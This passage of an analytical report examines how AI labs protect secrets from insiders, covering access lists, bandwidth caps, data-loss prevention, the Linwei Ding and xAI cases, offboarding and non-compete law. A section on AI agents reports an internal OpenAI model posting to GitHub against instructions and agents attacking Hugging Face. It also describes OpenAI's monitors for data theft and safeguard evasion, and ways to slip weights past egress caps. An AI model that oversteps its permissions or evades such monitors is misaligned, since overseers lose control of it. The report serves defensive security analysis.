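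Compartments also hide work from people who could improve it. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the tents frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, and that fewer people can work on a locked-down model. Two teams may spend months on the same idea, or one may repeat an experiment that has already failed for the other. Nobody has published a measurement of these effects for an AI lab. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that securing its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it was referring mostly to isolating models and gave no figure.

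A lab can use the earlier formula to roughly estimate its expected loss from a single secret over a year as *L* × (1 − exp(−*nr*)), where *L* is what a leak would cost in dollars, *n* is the number of people who know the secret, and *r* is the yearly rate at which each of them leaks it. Adding one more person raises the expected loss by about *Lr* × exp(−*nr*). In the table, *L* is $100 million.

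| People who already know | Yearly cost of adding one more, *r* = 0.001 | Yearly cost of adding one more, *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $98,000 | $819,000 |
| 60 | $94,000 | $549,000 |
| 400 | $67,000 | $18,000 |
| 3,000 | $5,000 | almost nothing |

If an engineer who costs the lab $1.5 million a year would otherwise spend two months rediscovering the secret, telling her saves $250,000. The lab should add her to a list of 20 people at the lower leak rate but not at the higher one. No lab knows its leak rate well, so this estimate is too rough to decide close cases. It is still good enough to identify some wasteful refusals, such as keeping an engineer from a minor technique that would cost the lab $1 million if it leaked.

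Giving one more person access to a secret adds less risk when many people already know it, because a secret known to thousands will probably leak anyway. The lab would therefore do better to keep very short access lists for a few secrets and share most of the rest internally than to trim every long list a little.

Commercial pressure discourages labs from restricting access. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that the company invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. DePue's point applies less to a short access list for one recipe than to rules that slow everyone down, because most staff would never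 notice the list.

Access lists can also be unfair. Cryptopolitan reports that some insiders and observers worried that OpenAI's measures might alienate employees of Asian descent or put them under suspicion because of their nationality. An owner who can refuse requests without giving a reason could discriminate unnoticed. Owners should record the reason for each refusal, and the lab should let employees appeal to someone outside the project.

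Limiting access does the most harm when it shuts out people who check whether a model is safe. Reasoning models such as o1 write out their steps in words, which lets researchers look for signs of bad intentions. A new model design could weaken that check, and a safety team that doesn't know about the design can't warn anyone. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 said they had raised concerns inside the company about designs that would make models more capable but harder to understand. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute, and not for raising concerns.

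Whoever is right, these researchers evidently knew about the designs. OpenAI told CBS News that its safety teams are "privy to internal insights that require deep trust" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Removing safety staff from OpenAI's most restricted projects would reduce the risk of a leak but make a dangerous design easier to miss. The company could instead give them a clear way to consult outsiders. When it paused many research tasks in August to meet stricter security rules, it did at least move safety tasks to the new systems first.

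Outside reviewers have less access. Anthropic agreed in the autumn to give staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools. It excluded some categories of information, including model architectures, because it saw a high risk that they would leak. METR can still learn a great deal by testing how a model behaves, but it may not be able to tell whether an unusual result comes from the model's architecture, or whether the next architecture will make its tests less reliable.

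Anthropic's caution is understandable because outside reviewers may work with several competing labs, but a very small number of them would add limited risk. If each of two reviewers were ten times as likely to leak as an employee in the example, adding both to a list of 20 would raise the chance of a leak within a year by about two percentage points. For a secret worth $100 million, the added expected loss is about $2 million a year. A lab might reasonably refuse to accept that loss for every minor technique, but it is small compared with the value of an independent check on a design that could make the lab's models harder to control.

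## Blocking and detecting unauthorised disclosure

A researcher with authorised access to a training recipe can still email it to herself, photograph it or describe it to someone outside the lab. A lab can block some of these routes and monitor others, but the controls that best protect model weights do very little to protect ideas.

### Capping outbound data

An egress control is a technical limit on the data leaving a company's systems. The simplest kind caps the transfer speed. The lab keeps its model weights on machines that can reach the outside only through a few gateways, and each gateway sends no more than a set amount of data per second. A thief who breaks into those machines then needs a long time to copy the weights out, which gives the security team time to notice.

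The table shows how long it takes to transfer four items out of the lab at an ordinary office connection speed and under a tight speed cap. The item sizes are rounded assumptions.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 14,000 pages with screenshots | 1.4 gigabytes | 11 seconds | 3 hours |
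| 50,000 lines of code | 2 megabytes | Under a second | 16 seconds |
| A one-sentence training trick | 200 bytes | Under a second | Under a second |

A limit on outbound data that delays the theft of model weights by three months doesn't noticeably delay the leak of an algorithmic trick. Such limits also can't stop staff from disclosing the trick in conversation, a risk that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say technical controls alone can't address.

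The best-known public account of such a cap is Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, from May 2025. ASL-3 is the third of the company's AI safety levels, which set stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, including bandwidth limits that it described as preliminary. It expected to lower these limits over time, until a thief would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed. In a report published with the announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

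A thief has several ways around a cap on outgoing data. Storing the model's numbers less precisely can shrink the file to a quarter of its size, cutting the time needed to copy it out from 93 days to 23, and the model usually still works well. Someone with access to the building can carry out a disk. A thief can also hide the data in traffic the lab has to allow. If a lab sends customers 10 million answers a day at two kilobytes each, 20 gigabytes leave daily, and a thief sending data disguised as answers at the same rate could take a terabyte in 50 days. A cap therefore works best on machines that don't serve customers.

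Anthropic designed these protections mainly to stop outsiders. In its policy at the time, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" but excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, as quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

### Requiring a second person

Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to its model weights. One person requests access and the software grants it only after another approves, so a thief needs an accomplice or a careless approver.

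Careless approvers are the bigger problem. Approvers who examined every request properly would stop nearly all the employees who would misuse access to the weights, but if they approve nine requests in ten without checking, they stop only a tenth of those employees. Fast growth makes this worse, because an approver who has never met the person asking can't easily tell whether the request makes sense.

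The rule also can't cover everyday reading. If each day 4,000 employees each opened 20 confidential documents, someone would have to approve 80,000 requests. The rule suits rare and dangerous actions, such as copying weights, exporting a whole code repository or raising the bandwidth cap.

### Recognising files on their way out

Data-loss prevention software inspects files as employees upload them, email them or copy them to a USB stick. It looks for labels such as "restricted", for digital fingerprints of known documents, and for features such as an internal author's name. When it finds a match, it can block the transfer, ask the employee for a reason or record the event for later review.

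Data-loss-prevention software works well against haste and carelessness. An engineer who attaches the wrong file gets a warning and usually stops. But the software recognises a document by features that a determined person can remove. Retyping a training recipe or photographing it on screen with a personal phone removes them all. Linwei Ding used a method nearly as simple at Google. According to his US indictment, he copied material from source files into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

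### How Google missed Linwei Ding

Google had most of these controls. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), it logged transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, restricted sensitive files to staff who needed them, and automatically limited the network access of employees travelling in China. It also compared where people used their door badges with where they logged in, to alert its security team when someone appeared to be in two places at once.

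Ding wrote software for the data centres where Google trains AI models, so he had permission to read much of what he took. He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He began on 21 May 2022 with 129 files, according to The Wire China, a news site that covered his trial. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. The full collection was over 14,000 pages long, of which prosecutors said 2,425 contained trade secrets.

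Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that copying the text this way had stripped out details that the company's software relied on, such as the author's identifier and the document's original folder. Google's software also logged about six million uploads and downloads a day, which made Ding's files harder to spot. They made up roughly one event in two million over the period.

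That explains why no one spotted a particular file, but it doesn't explain as well why no one noticed the pattern of uploads. A simple count of each person's uploads to personal accounts would have shown 129 in one day, whatever the files contained. Such counts may have been less useful to Google than to other companies, because Google's staff use Google Drive for both work and private life.

The software did catch Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded another 66 files to a second personal account while in China raising money for his own company. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, and the security team worried that he might be planning to hire colleagues away. On 8 December an investigator called him by video, and Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and wasn't leaving Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the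 investigator closed the case.

The earlier uploads were already in Google's logs. A search of his history that day would have found them, three weeks before Google did.

Google also failed to notice that Ding was in China while his badge was being scanned at its office. He had given the badge to an intern, who scanned it on three days. The intern testified that people often swiped badges for each other after Google began requiring staff to come in. If so, comparing badge scans with employees' locations may have produced so many harmless mismatches that it was of little use.

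Ding resigned on 26 December. Two or three days later, someone outside Google told the company that he had presented himself in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. Google suspended his network access within about an hour, but his laptop still worked. The next morning he went to the office and deleted thousands of PDF files from the laptop, which Google did not lock remotely until half an hour later. The logs recorded the deletions, so he gained little, but a lab that suspends someone's account should lock their devices at the same time.

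The US Department of Justice said Ding also downloaded the files to his own computer that December. Prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that he had sent them to anyone. His lawyers called them personal notes, and an expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them.

The jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. Judge Vince Chhabria later threw out the seven espionage counts because Ding took the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to help China's government came from the last months of 2023, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

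Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement on the theft counts. Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" and sentenced Ding to just under a year, above the standard range of zero to six months. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). A lab shouldn't expect the threat of prison to deter much theft, since one of the most thoroughly documented thefts in the industry led to a sentence of less than a year.

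Better software would still have missed knowledge passed on from memory, as an exchange from the trial shows. In August 2022 the chairman of a Chinese start-up that had hired Ding asked him over WeChat, a messaging app, to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal library. When the chairman asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge no longer was once someone had left the job.

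### Monitoring behaviour while everything changes

At RAND's third security level, a lab adds behaviour monitoring, software that learns each user's normal activity and flags departures from it. It might flag a researcher who usually opens ten documents a day and suddenly opens 400, or someone who starts downloading code at three in the morning. Because it doesn't need to recognise the files being copied, it can catch copying that data-loss prevention misses.

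Anomaly detection software compares people's behaviour with their own past behaviour, and newcomers don't have enough history for that. At the growing lab in the earlier example, roughly 600 people are in their first 90 days. The software can compare them with their teammates instead, but that doesn't help much if the team was formed last month. New staff also behave unusually for innocent reasons. They read far more widely than their colleagues and open things by mistake.

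Growth also changes which files long-serving staff open. When a lab starts a project or splits a team, hundreds of people may open unfamiliar files in the same week. The security team must then either investigate them all or make the monitoring software less sensitive while everyone settles in, and a thief who knows this will copy files during a reorganisation.

If an employee takes too much information from the start, software that profiles their behaviour will treat this as normal. Ding kept copious notes from his first day at Google, so his note-taking would have looked routine, but his first batch of uploads would still have stood out.

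AI agents make theft even harder to detect. If an agent uses its owner's account and 400 documents are accessed in a short time, the software can't distinguish theft from a literature review the owner requested. Giving each agent its own account fixes this, and lets the lab block the agent without locking the owner out.

### How many alarms are false

Like vetting, even good monitoring software will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 4 of a lab's 4,000 employees are leaking, and that the system catches 90 per cent of leakers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. On average it flags 3.6 leakers and about 40 innocent people, so about one in twelve of the people flagged is a leaker. The table changes one assumption at a time, and all the rates are invented.

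| Assumption | Leakers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.6 | 40 | 8% |
| Half the staff are new, and the system wrongly flags 3% of them | 3.6 | 80 | 4% |
| Two of the four leakers only talk | 1.8 | 40 | 4% |
| Less sensitive setting: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 2.4 | 4 | 38% |
| A second check confirms 90% of flagged leakers and 5% of flagged innocents | 3.2 | 2 | 62% |

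The second check helps most, and it can be simple. For instance, an analyst could search the flagged person's uploads over the past year, which Google didn't do on 8 December. At an hour each, 44 searches take about a week of one analyst's time. But the figure of 62 per cent holds only if the two checks' errors are unrelated. Both checks may wrongly flag a new employee who reads widely and works odd hours.

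An error rate also means very little to a buyer unless the vendor states the period it covers. If the system flags 1 per cent of innocent staff every month, the lab gets about 480 false alarms a year. At 1 per cent a day, it gets 40 every day, and analysts will soon stop reading them properly.

With one flag in twelve correct, a flag justifies a quiet look at the records. It doesn't justify suspending someone or telling her manager.

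### Marked copies and planted details

A lab can also trace leaks by giving each reader a slightly different copy of a document and recording who received which. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker with emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. Twelve such gaps give 2^12, or 4,096, different versions, enough for every employee at a lab of 4,000.

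A journalist who retypes the email removes this kind of mark. Small differences in wording survive retyping but not paraphrasing, which a chatbot can do in seconds. Two employees can also find the differences by comparing their copies. A mark identifies the copy that leaked but not the person who leaked it, since someone else may have photographed the recipient's screen or used her password.

Planted false details work in a similar way. The lab gives two teams different code names for the same project. If a newspaper prints the code name given to the second team, the lab knows to investigate that team. The details have to be ones that nobody will act on. Someone could use a false batch size in a real training run, and on a $1 billion run that mistake would cost the lab more than most leaks.

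Marks and false details are much better at finding people who leak to the press than people who help competitors, because the lab can inspect what a newspaper publishes but never sees the copy of a stolen recipe that a rival quietly uses.

A lab can use decoy files to detect snooping. It creates a document called something like "final training recipe" and sets an alarm to go off when someone opens it. Because nobody needs the file for their work, there should be few false alarms. However, an AI assistant that indexes every file will also open the decoys, so the lab has to configure its own software to ignore them.

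### Leaks without a thief

None of this prevents a lab from publishing its own secrets by mistake. Fortune reported that in March 2026 Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible online, including a draft announcement of its unreleased model Mythos. Within days Anthropic also published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, by including a debugging file in a routine update. Outsiders could recover about half a million lines of code from that file. Anthropic blamed human error for both incidents. Neither exposed model weights, but the second let competitors read how the company had built one of its most successful products, and copies of the code spread too quickly for Anthropic to recall them.

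Behaviour monitoring would not have caught either mistake, because the people involved were doing their jobs as usual. The data also left through publishing channels, which egress controls have to leave open.

Better checks at the publishing step would help prevent accidental leaks. Software can compare each release with a list of the files it should contain and block the release if it finds an extra one. It can also block a package that has suddenly grown in size. A website's storage can keep every file private until someone deliberately publishes it, and the lab can run a daily test from outside its network that tries to open unpublished files without a password. These measures are inexpensive and don't depend on new employees knowing the release process.

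### AI agents as a route out

An AI agent can leak information without any person intending it. It often has its user's permissions, an internet connection and a task it will try hard to complete. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had posted to public GitHub against its instructions. A lab can dismiss an employee who does this, but ending one agent's session may not remove the risk, because the same model may be running in thousands of others.

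After its agents attacked Hugging Face that month, OpenAI tightened security where it trains and tests models. It reduced standing privileges and cut riskier tasks off from the internet more thoroughly. It designed these barriers so that breaking into one task or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models use tools.

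The new monitoring examines a model much more closely than any employer could examine a person. Small detectors check the model's internal activity for every word or part of a word it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers.

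Responding to an alert within an hour is fast enough to protect weights but not insights. Under a cap of one megabit per second, 450 megabytes can leave in an hour, which is less than 0.05% of a one-terabyte model but over 200 times the size of the codebase in the first table. So a lab that worries about its methods has to block an agent's route to the internet in advance, and use the alert to find out what it has lost.

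### Searching staff messages

The same AI tools make it easier to investigate employees. In early 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff used a special version of ChatGPT to look for press sources. When an article about the company appeared, they reportedly gave the text to the tool, which could search internal documents as well as employees' emails and Slack messages. It suggested which files or channels contained the leaked facts and who could open them.

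Such a search finds people who had the information, but it doesn't show who passed it on. Suppose 120 people knew a fact in an article and 15 of them discussed it on Slack. The search will probably rank those 15 at the top, although a careful source would have avoided mentioning it on Slack and called the journalist from a private phone. An investigator may then give the first few names far too much weight.

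US employers can generally read messages on work accounts, though some states, including New York, require them to tell staff about electronic monitoring. European law is stricter. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect a worker whose employer read his private messages without warning him that it might. A Californian lab therefore can't simply apply its monitoring rules to offices in London or Zurich.

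Monitoring can also backfire. Chase Thiel and colleagues (2022) gave about 200 American workers a task with an opportunity to cheat, and those who knew they were under surveillance cheated more. The researchers attributed this to people feeling less responsible for their conduct when they feel watched. Cheating on a small task is very different from selling a training recipe, so this is weak evidence about labs. But a lab relies on its staff to report strange approaches and their own mistakes, and it would lose a great deal if they began to see the security team as an opponent.

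Still, without logs, a lab could not have worked out what Ding took. The better compromise is to record activity on company systems widely but restrict who may look at the records. Software can check for bulk copying without anyone reading a message. Opening a named person's messages should require a written reason and two approvals, one of them from outside the security team. The lab should also log these searches, because an investigator who can read everyone's mail is an insider with more access than almost any researcher.

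The lab should also tell staff what it records and keep the records only as long as investigations need them. Ding's first uploads came 19 months before Google found them, so deleting logs after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence of them. It would be reasonable to keep upload records for two years and message contents for a much shorter period.

Searches for the source of a press leak need the strictest rules because they may expose someone who was reporting a danger, and the law sometimes protects such reports. Even when an article is embarrassing, the lab should determine whether it revealed a secret before searching for the source. A search protects something valuable if the article revealed a training method, but if it revealed only that employees are unhappy, the lab would do better not to search their messages.

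## When staff leave

A lab has little time to act once a researcher resigns. Two weeks' notice is customary in the US, but most employees there can quit without giving any. Before she leaves, the lab can collect its laptops and files and close her accounts, but she will still remember its research. In California, the lab can rarely stop her from starting work at a competitor immediately.

### The offboarding procedure

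Offboarding is the series of steps a company takes when someone leaves. The table lists them in order for a researcher who gives two weeks' notice.

| When | Step | Who does it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hour she resigns | Notice: record the time and ask where she is going | Her manager, who tells personnel and security | The manager keeps quiet for days, hoping to change her mind |
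| The same day | Reduced access: remove her from every project she won't be handing over | The owner of each access list | Her team says it still needs her |
| The first week | Review of her recent downloads and uploads | A security analyst | The analysts have too many leavers to check |
| The last day | Recovery of devices | IT staff | She works remotely, or has a second laptop that nobody recorded |
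| The last day, at a set hour | End of every login | IT staff | Some accounts are outside the central login system |
| The last day | Exit interview | Personnel and a senior researcher from her team | Nobody present knows which of her methods are secret |
| The last day | Written reminder of her obligations | A company lawyer | The letter is the same for everyone |
| After 7, 30 and 90 days | Later checks for logins and missed copying | A security analyst | Nobody has the job of doing them |

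Some companies escort people out as soon as they say they are joining a competitor. This prevents copying after notice, but staff who expect it can copy what they want before they resign. The review therefore has to cover the months before notice as well as the days after it. Ninety days before notice is a reasonable minimum, with a longer period for anyone who knew the most valuable secrets.

The review is also the step most likely to fail when many people leave at once, because it needs skilled analysts. Suppose each review takes six hours and the lab has 60 analyst hours a week. If it loses 450 people a year, or about nine a week, reviews take up 54 of those hours. If a rival then hires another 30 people in one week, the analysts have 234 hours of work, which will take them almost four weeks even if they ignore everyone who resigns later. By then, most of the group will have been gone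 for two weeks. The lab should therefore review people in order of how much they knew, rather than when they resigned.

It is easy to miss some of a departing employee's accounts. After IT staff delete her from the central login system, she may still have access through a contractor's website, a password her team shares, or an access key she wrote into a program. Her AI agents may also keep running after she leaves. IT staff should try to use her old accounts the next day to check that they no longer work.

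At the exit interview, the lab can ask departing employees whether they have any work files on their phones or in personal accounts, and let them hand these over without penalty. Many honest people will find some. Counihan and colleagues recommend that leavers also sign a sworn certificate that they have returned everything. A false certificate gives the lab a stronger legal claim, but signing one doesn't show that everything was returned.

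### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

The best public example of an offboarding that went wrong comes from xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, a former engineer. Li joined in February 2024 as one of the company's first 20 or so engineers and had access to all the technology behind Grok, its AI model. He has denied wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

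xAI alleges the following sequence of events in 2025:

- **25 July:** Li received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares, and the same day copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal account. He renamed and compressed the files and deleted his system logs.
- **28 July:** He resigned.
- **1 August:** On his last day, he signed a certificate that he had searched for xAI's documents and returned them all.
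- **11 August:** xAI found the copying in a routine review of its security logs and wrote to him. He changed the password to the account that day.
- **14 and 15 August:** With his lawyer present, he admitted taking the files and gave xAI a handwritten statement.
- **18 August:** He agreed to let investigators search his devices and accounts, but did not supply the new password and later said he couldn't remember it.
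- **28 August:** xAI sued him.

Software recorded the copying, but xAI did not look at the records until 17 days later, ten days after Li had left. A review between his resignation and his last day could have found the same evidence while he was still an employee. xAI says it let him leave without investigating further because of the certificate he signed, which is a good reason to finish the review before asking anyone to sign one.

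Counihan and colleagues suggest watching valuable employees more closely when they sell shares or start interviewing elsewhere. Li's sale would have been an obvious signal at a small start-up, but an almost useless one at a lab where thousands of employees sell shares on the same day.

Judge Rita Lin ruled quickly once xAI went to court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), issued on 2 September, gave Li three business days to surrender his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI had confirmed that its files were gone. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to him.

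The order shows that a court can recover files but not what a former employee remembers. It covered files, and its ban on Li working for a competitor was due to end once xAI had confirmed their deletion, even though Li would still know how Grok worked.

A criminal investigation then slowed the civil case. The FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a collection of posts by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. Li argued that identifying his accounts would amount to testifying against himself. On 9 September the judge ruled that he had to answer xAI's questions but could refuse individual ones on that ground. A lab that calls in prosecutors may therefore find it harder to learn from a former employee where its files went.

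### What a leaver remembers

A researcher who returns every file may still not know which of her ideas belong to her former employer. She learned to train models at university, from published papers and from colleagues, and she probably can't say where she picked up each habit. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy showed in 1989 how easily people lose track of where an idea came from. They had people take turns thinking of examples of a category, then asked them to recall their own answers and produce new ones. In all three experiments, some people gave answers that others had already given, although they had been told not to.

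Secret ideas can become public after a researcher leaves. For example, another lab might publish a data-mixing method a month after she resigns. She could then use the published method, but not the three settings her old team had added to it. She may also work out something at her new lab that her old lab already knew but never told her.

Contracts often make it harder to separate a departing employee's general skill from a lab's secrets. xAI's agreement covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. Courts protect a narrower range of information. In *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020), which Apple won as the defendant, a Californian appeal court held that suing someone for using her own knowledge in a new job would be like retroactively banning her from competing. The ruling protects general skill, but it doesn't let people use every specific secret they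 have memorised.

The written reminder a researcher gets when she leaves is more useful if it names particular subjects, such as "the filtering experiments from spring", without describing the techniques. She should also have someone to ask when she is unsure what she can share. A lawyer at her old lab can tell her whether the lab considers a subject secret, and a lawyer at her new one can settle a doubtful case without telling the research team what the idea is.

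### Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law

A confidentiality agreement binds departing staff for as long as its terms say, often indefinitely. But a California court may refuse to enforce one that is too broad. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), an appeals court struck down a trading firm's confidentiality terms because they effectively barred a former employee from working in his field.

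The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court even without a contract. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it isn't generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The company must show that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used the secret. If it wins, a court can forbid further use and award damages, and may triple them if the theft was wilful and malicious. The Act doesn't let a court bar someone from taking a job outright, and any conditions on the new job must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely on what they know.

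Some US states go further and let a company argue that a departing employee will inevitably disclose its secrets. In the classic case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that barred a Pepsi manager for about five months from his new job at Quaker, which made the rival drink Gatorade. He had taken no files, but the judges thought he couldn't make decisions for Quaker without relying on what he knew of Pepsi's plans.

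California's courts reject that argument. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) a court refused to presume that a departing employee will disclose secrets, because this would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a competitor. California voids such clauses for employees. Since 2024 the ban has also covered agreements signed in other states, and employees can sue over them.

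A Californian lab that wants to act against someone who leaves usually has to prove that the person committed a specific wrong. This may be one reason companies file so many trade secret suits. Federal courts received 1,552 new suits in 2025, about 20 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since the Act took effect.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

xAI also sued OpenAI, in September 2025. Eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI that summer, and xAI accused OpenAI of luring them in order to get its secrets. Li was one of the eight. Another, Jimmy Fraiture, allegedly copied code to a personal device with AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-sharing tool. OpenAI replied that Li had never worked there and that Fraiture had deleted the material before he joined.

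Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. The suit did not "point to any misconduct by OpenAI", she wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). The recruits had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and two had allegedly copied files while negotiating their offers. But xAI did not claim that OpenAI had received the files or made a job conditional on getting them. xAI had earlier won an order that kept Li out of OpenAI, which also weakened its case because it left no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything he took.

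xAI's second attempt relied on Li's recruiting presentation, in which he allegedly described how xAI trained Grok 4. According to xAI, one slide carried the word "confidential". The judge saw innocent explanations for what OpenAI's engineers might have thought this meant. They could have taken it to refer to the recruitment process, for instance. She also held that asking about a candidate's work is not the same as asking for secrets, since otherwise employers would risk liability "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

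On 15 June the judge dismissed xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI for good, calling further attempts "futile", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*. OpenAI then asked for just over $1 million in legal fees. She refused on 30 September because xAI's claims, though they failed, were not baseless enough to justify an award, as Konnath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*. Her rulings on OpenAI did not decide xAI's separate suit against Li.

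Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have struggled to show that OpenAI had used its methods. In other industries, courts can sometimes infer this from a product. WeRide, a self-driving car company, won an early order against a competitor founded by its former chief executive. An expert had said nobody could have independently developed the competitor's driving abilities in the ten weeks since another senior employee left WeRide, and the competitor had put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof. That reasoning is much weaker for language models, because several labs often reach similar results within weeks of each other, and a stolen training trick may leave no visible sign.

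A lab therefore can't rely on suing a competitor to undo a leak. It has a better chance of getting files back from the person who took them, if it acts within days and has kept its logs.

### Paid notice in Britain

English law gives employers more power to delay a move. A court will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and lasts no longer than reasonably necessary. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the UK Supreme Court removed the words that made a six-month clause too broad and enforced the rest. Employers can also put someone who has resigned on garden leave. She does no work but stays employed on full pay, and can't join a competitor until her notice runs out.

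In April 2025 Business Insider, citing former employees, reported that Google DeepMind was holding some of its UK staff to non-competes. These reportedly lasted six months for many people working on Gemini and a year for some senior researchers. Google said its contracts followed market standards and that it used non-competes selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that every week someone from DeepMind contacted him in despair to ask how to escape.

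Paid leave gives the secrets that departing employees remember time to go out of date. In the earlier example, 450 people leave each year with secrets that stay valuable for two years, so about 900 former employees know something useful. If each of them spends the first six months on paid leave, about 675 are free to use what they know. A year's leave reduces the number to 450. If secrets stay valuable for only six months, six months' leave reduces the number to zero.

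At an assumed average salary of $500,000, six months' leave for all 450 would cost the lab about $113 million a year. Limiting it to the 50 who know the most would cost about $13 million, which is modest compared with a secret worth $100 million. Good candidates may refuse to join, however, because a year away can damage a career in fast-moving research. Someone on leave can also still talk to friends.

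The UK may restrict non-competes. In November 2025 the government asked for views on several options, from limiting how long they can last to banning them completely.

### The Thinking Machines dispute

When a senior person leaves for a competitor, the two companies may disagree about whether they resigned. On 14 January 2026, Mira Murati, chief executive of Thinking Machines Lab, announced that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. About an hour later, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that Zoph was returning to OpenAI, along with Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher.

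Wired reported a claim from someone close to Thinking Machines that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors and that the company had dismissed him for unethical conduct. But Simo wrote in a memo to OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about him.

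The accusation came from an unnamed source, and it would be wrong to treat it as established. Both companies also had reasons to prefer their own version. An employer may look for misconduct only after learning that someone is leaving, and a new employer wants its recruit to have a clean reputation.

Dated records would help a lab avoid this kind of argument. If it suspects a leak, it should write down the evidence and when it found it before discussing the person's future. If it starts looking only after the person resigns, it should record that too. A lab that loses three senior people in a day needs someone other than their managers to start the offboarding, since the managers may be among those leaving.

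### Paying people to stay

Retention pay can be a cash bonus or shares that an employee receives only if she stays until a certain date. In August 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving roughly 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses over two years, some worth millions of dollars. Such payments help a company keep its projects going, but they are less convincing as protection for secrets.

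Suppose that 100 researchers know a secret worth $100 million, that 18 of them leave each year, and that each departure has a 10 per cent chance of giving the secret to a competitor. The chance that at least one leaver gives it away is then 85 per cent a year. A $1 million bonus for each researcher would cost $100 million. If the bonuses halved departures, the chance would fall to 61 per cent, reducing the expected loss by about $24 million. If each departure had only a 1 per cent chance of giving the secret away, the reduction would be about $8 million. The security benefit alone doesn't justify the bonuses, though they might still be worthwhile once the lab counted the cost of replacing people. Bonuses are easier to justify for a handful of people who know many secrets.

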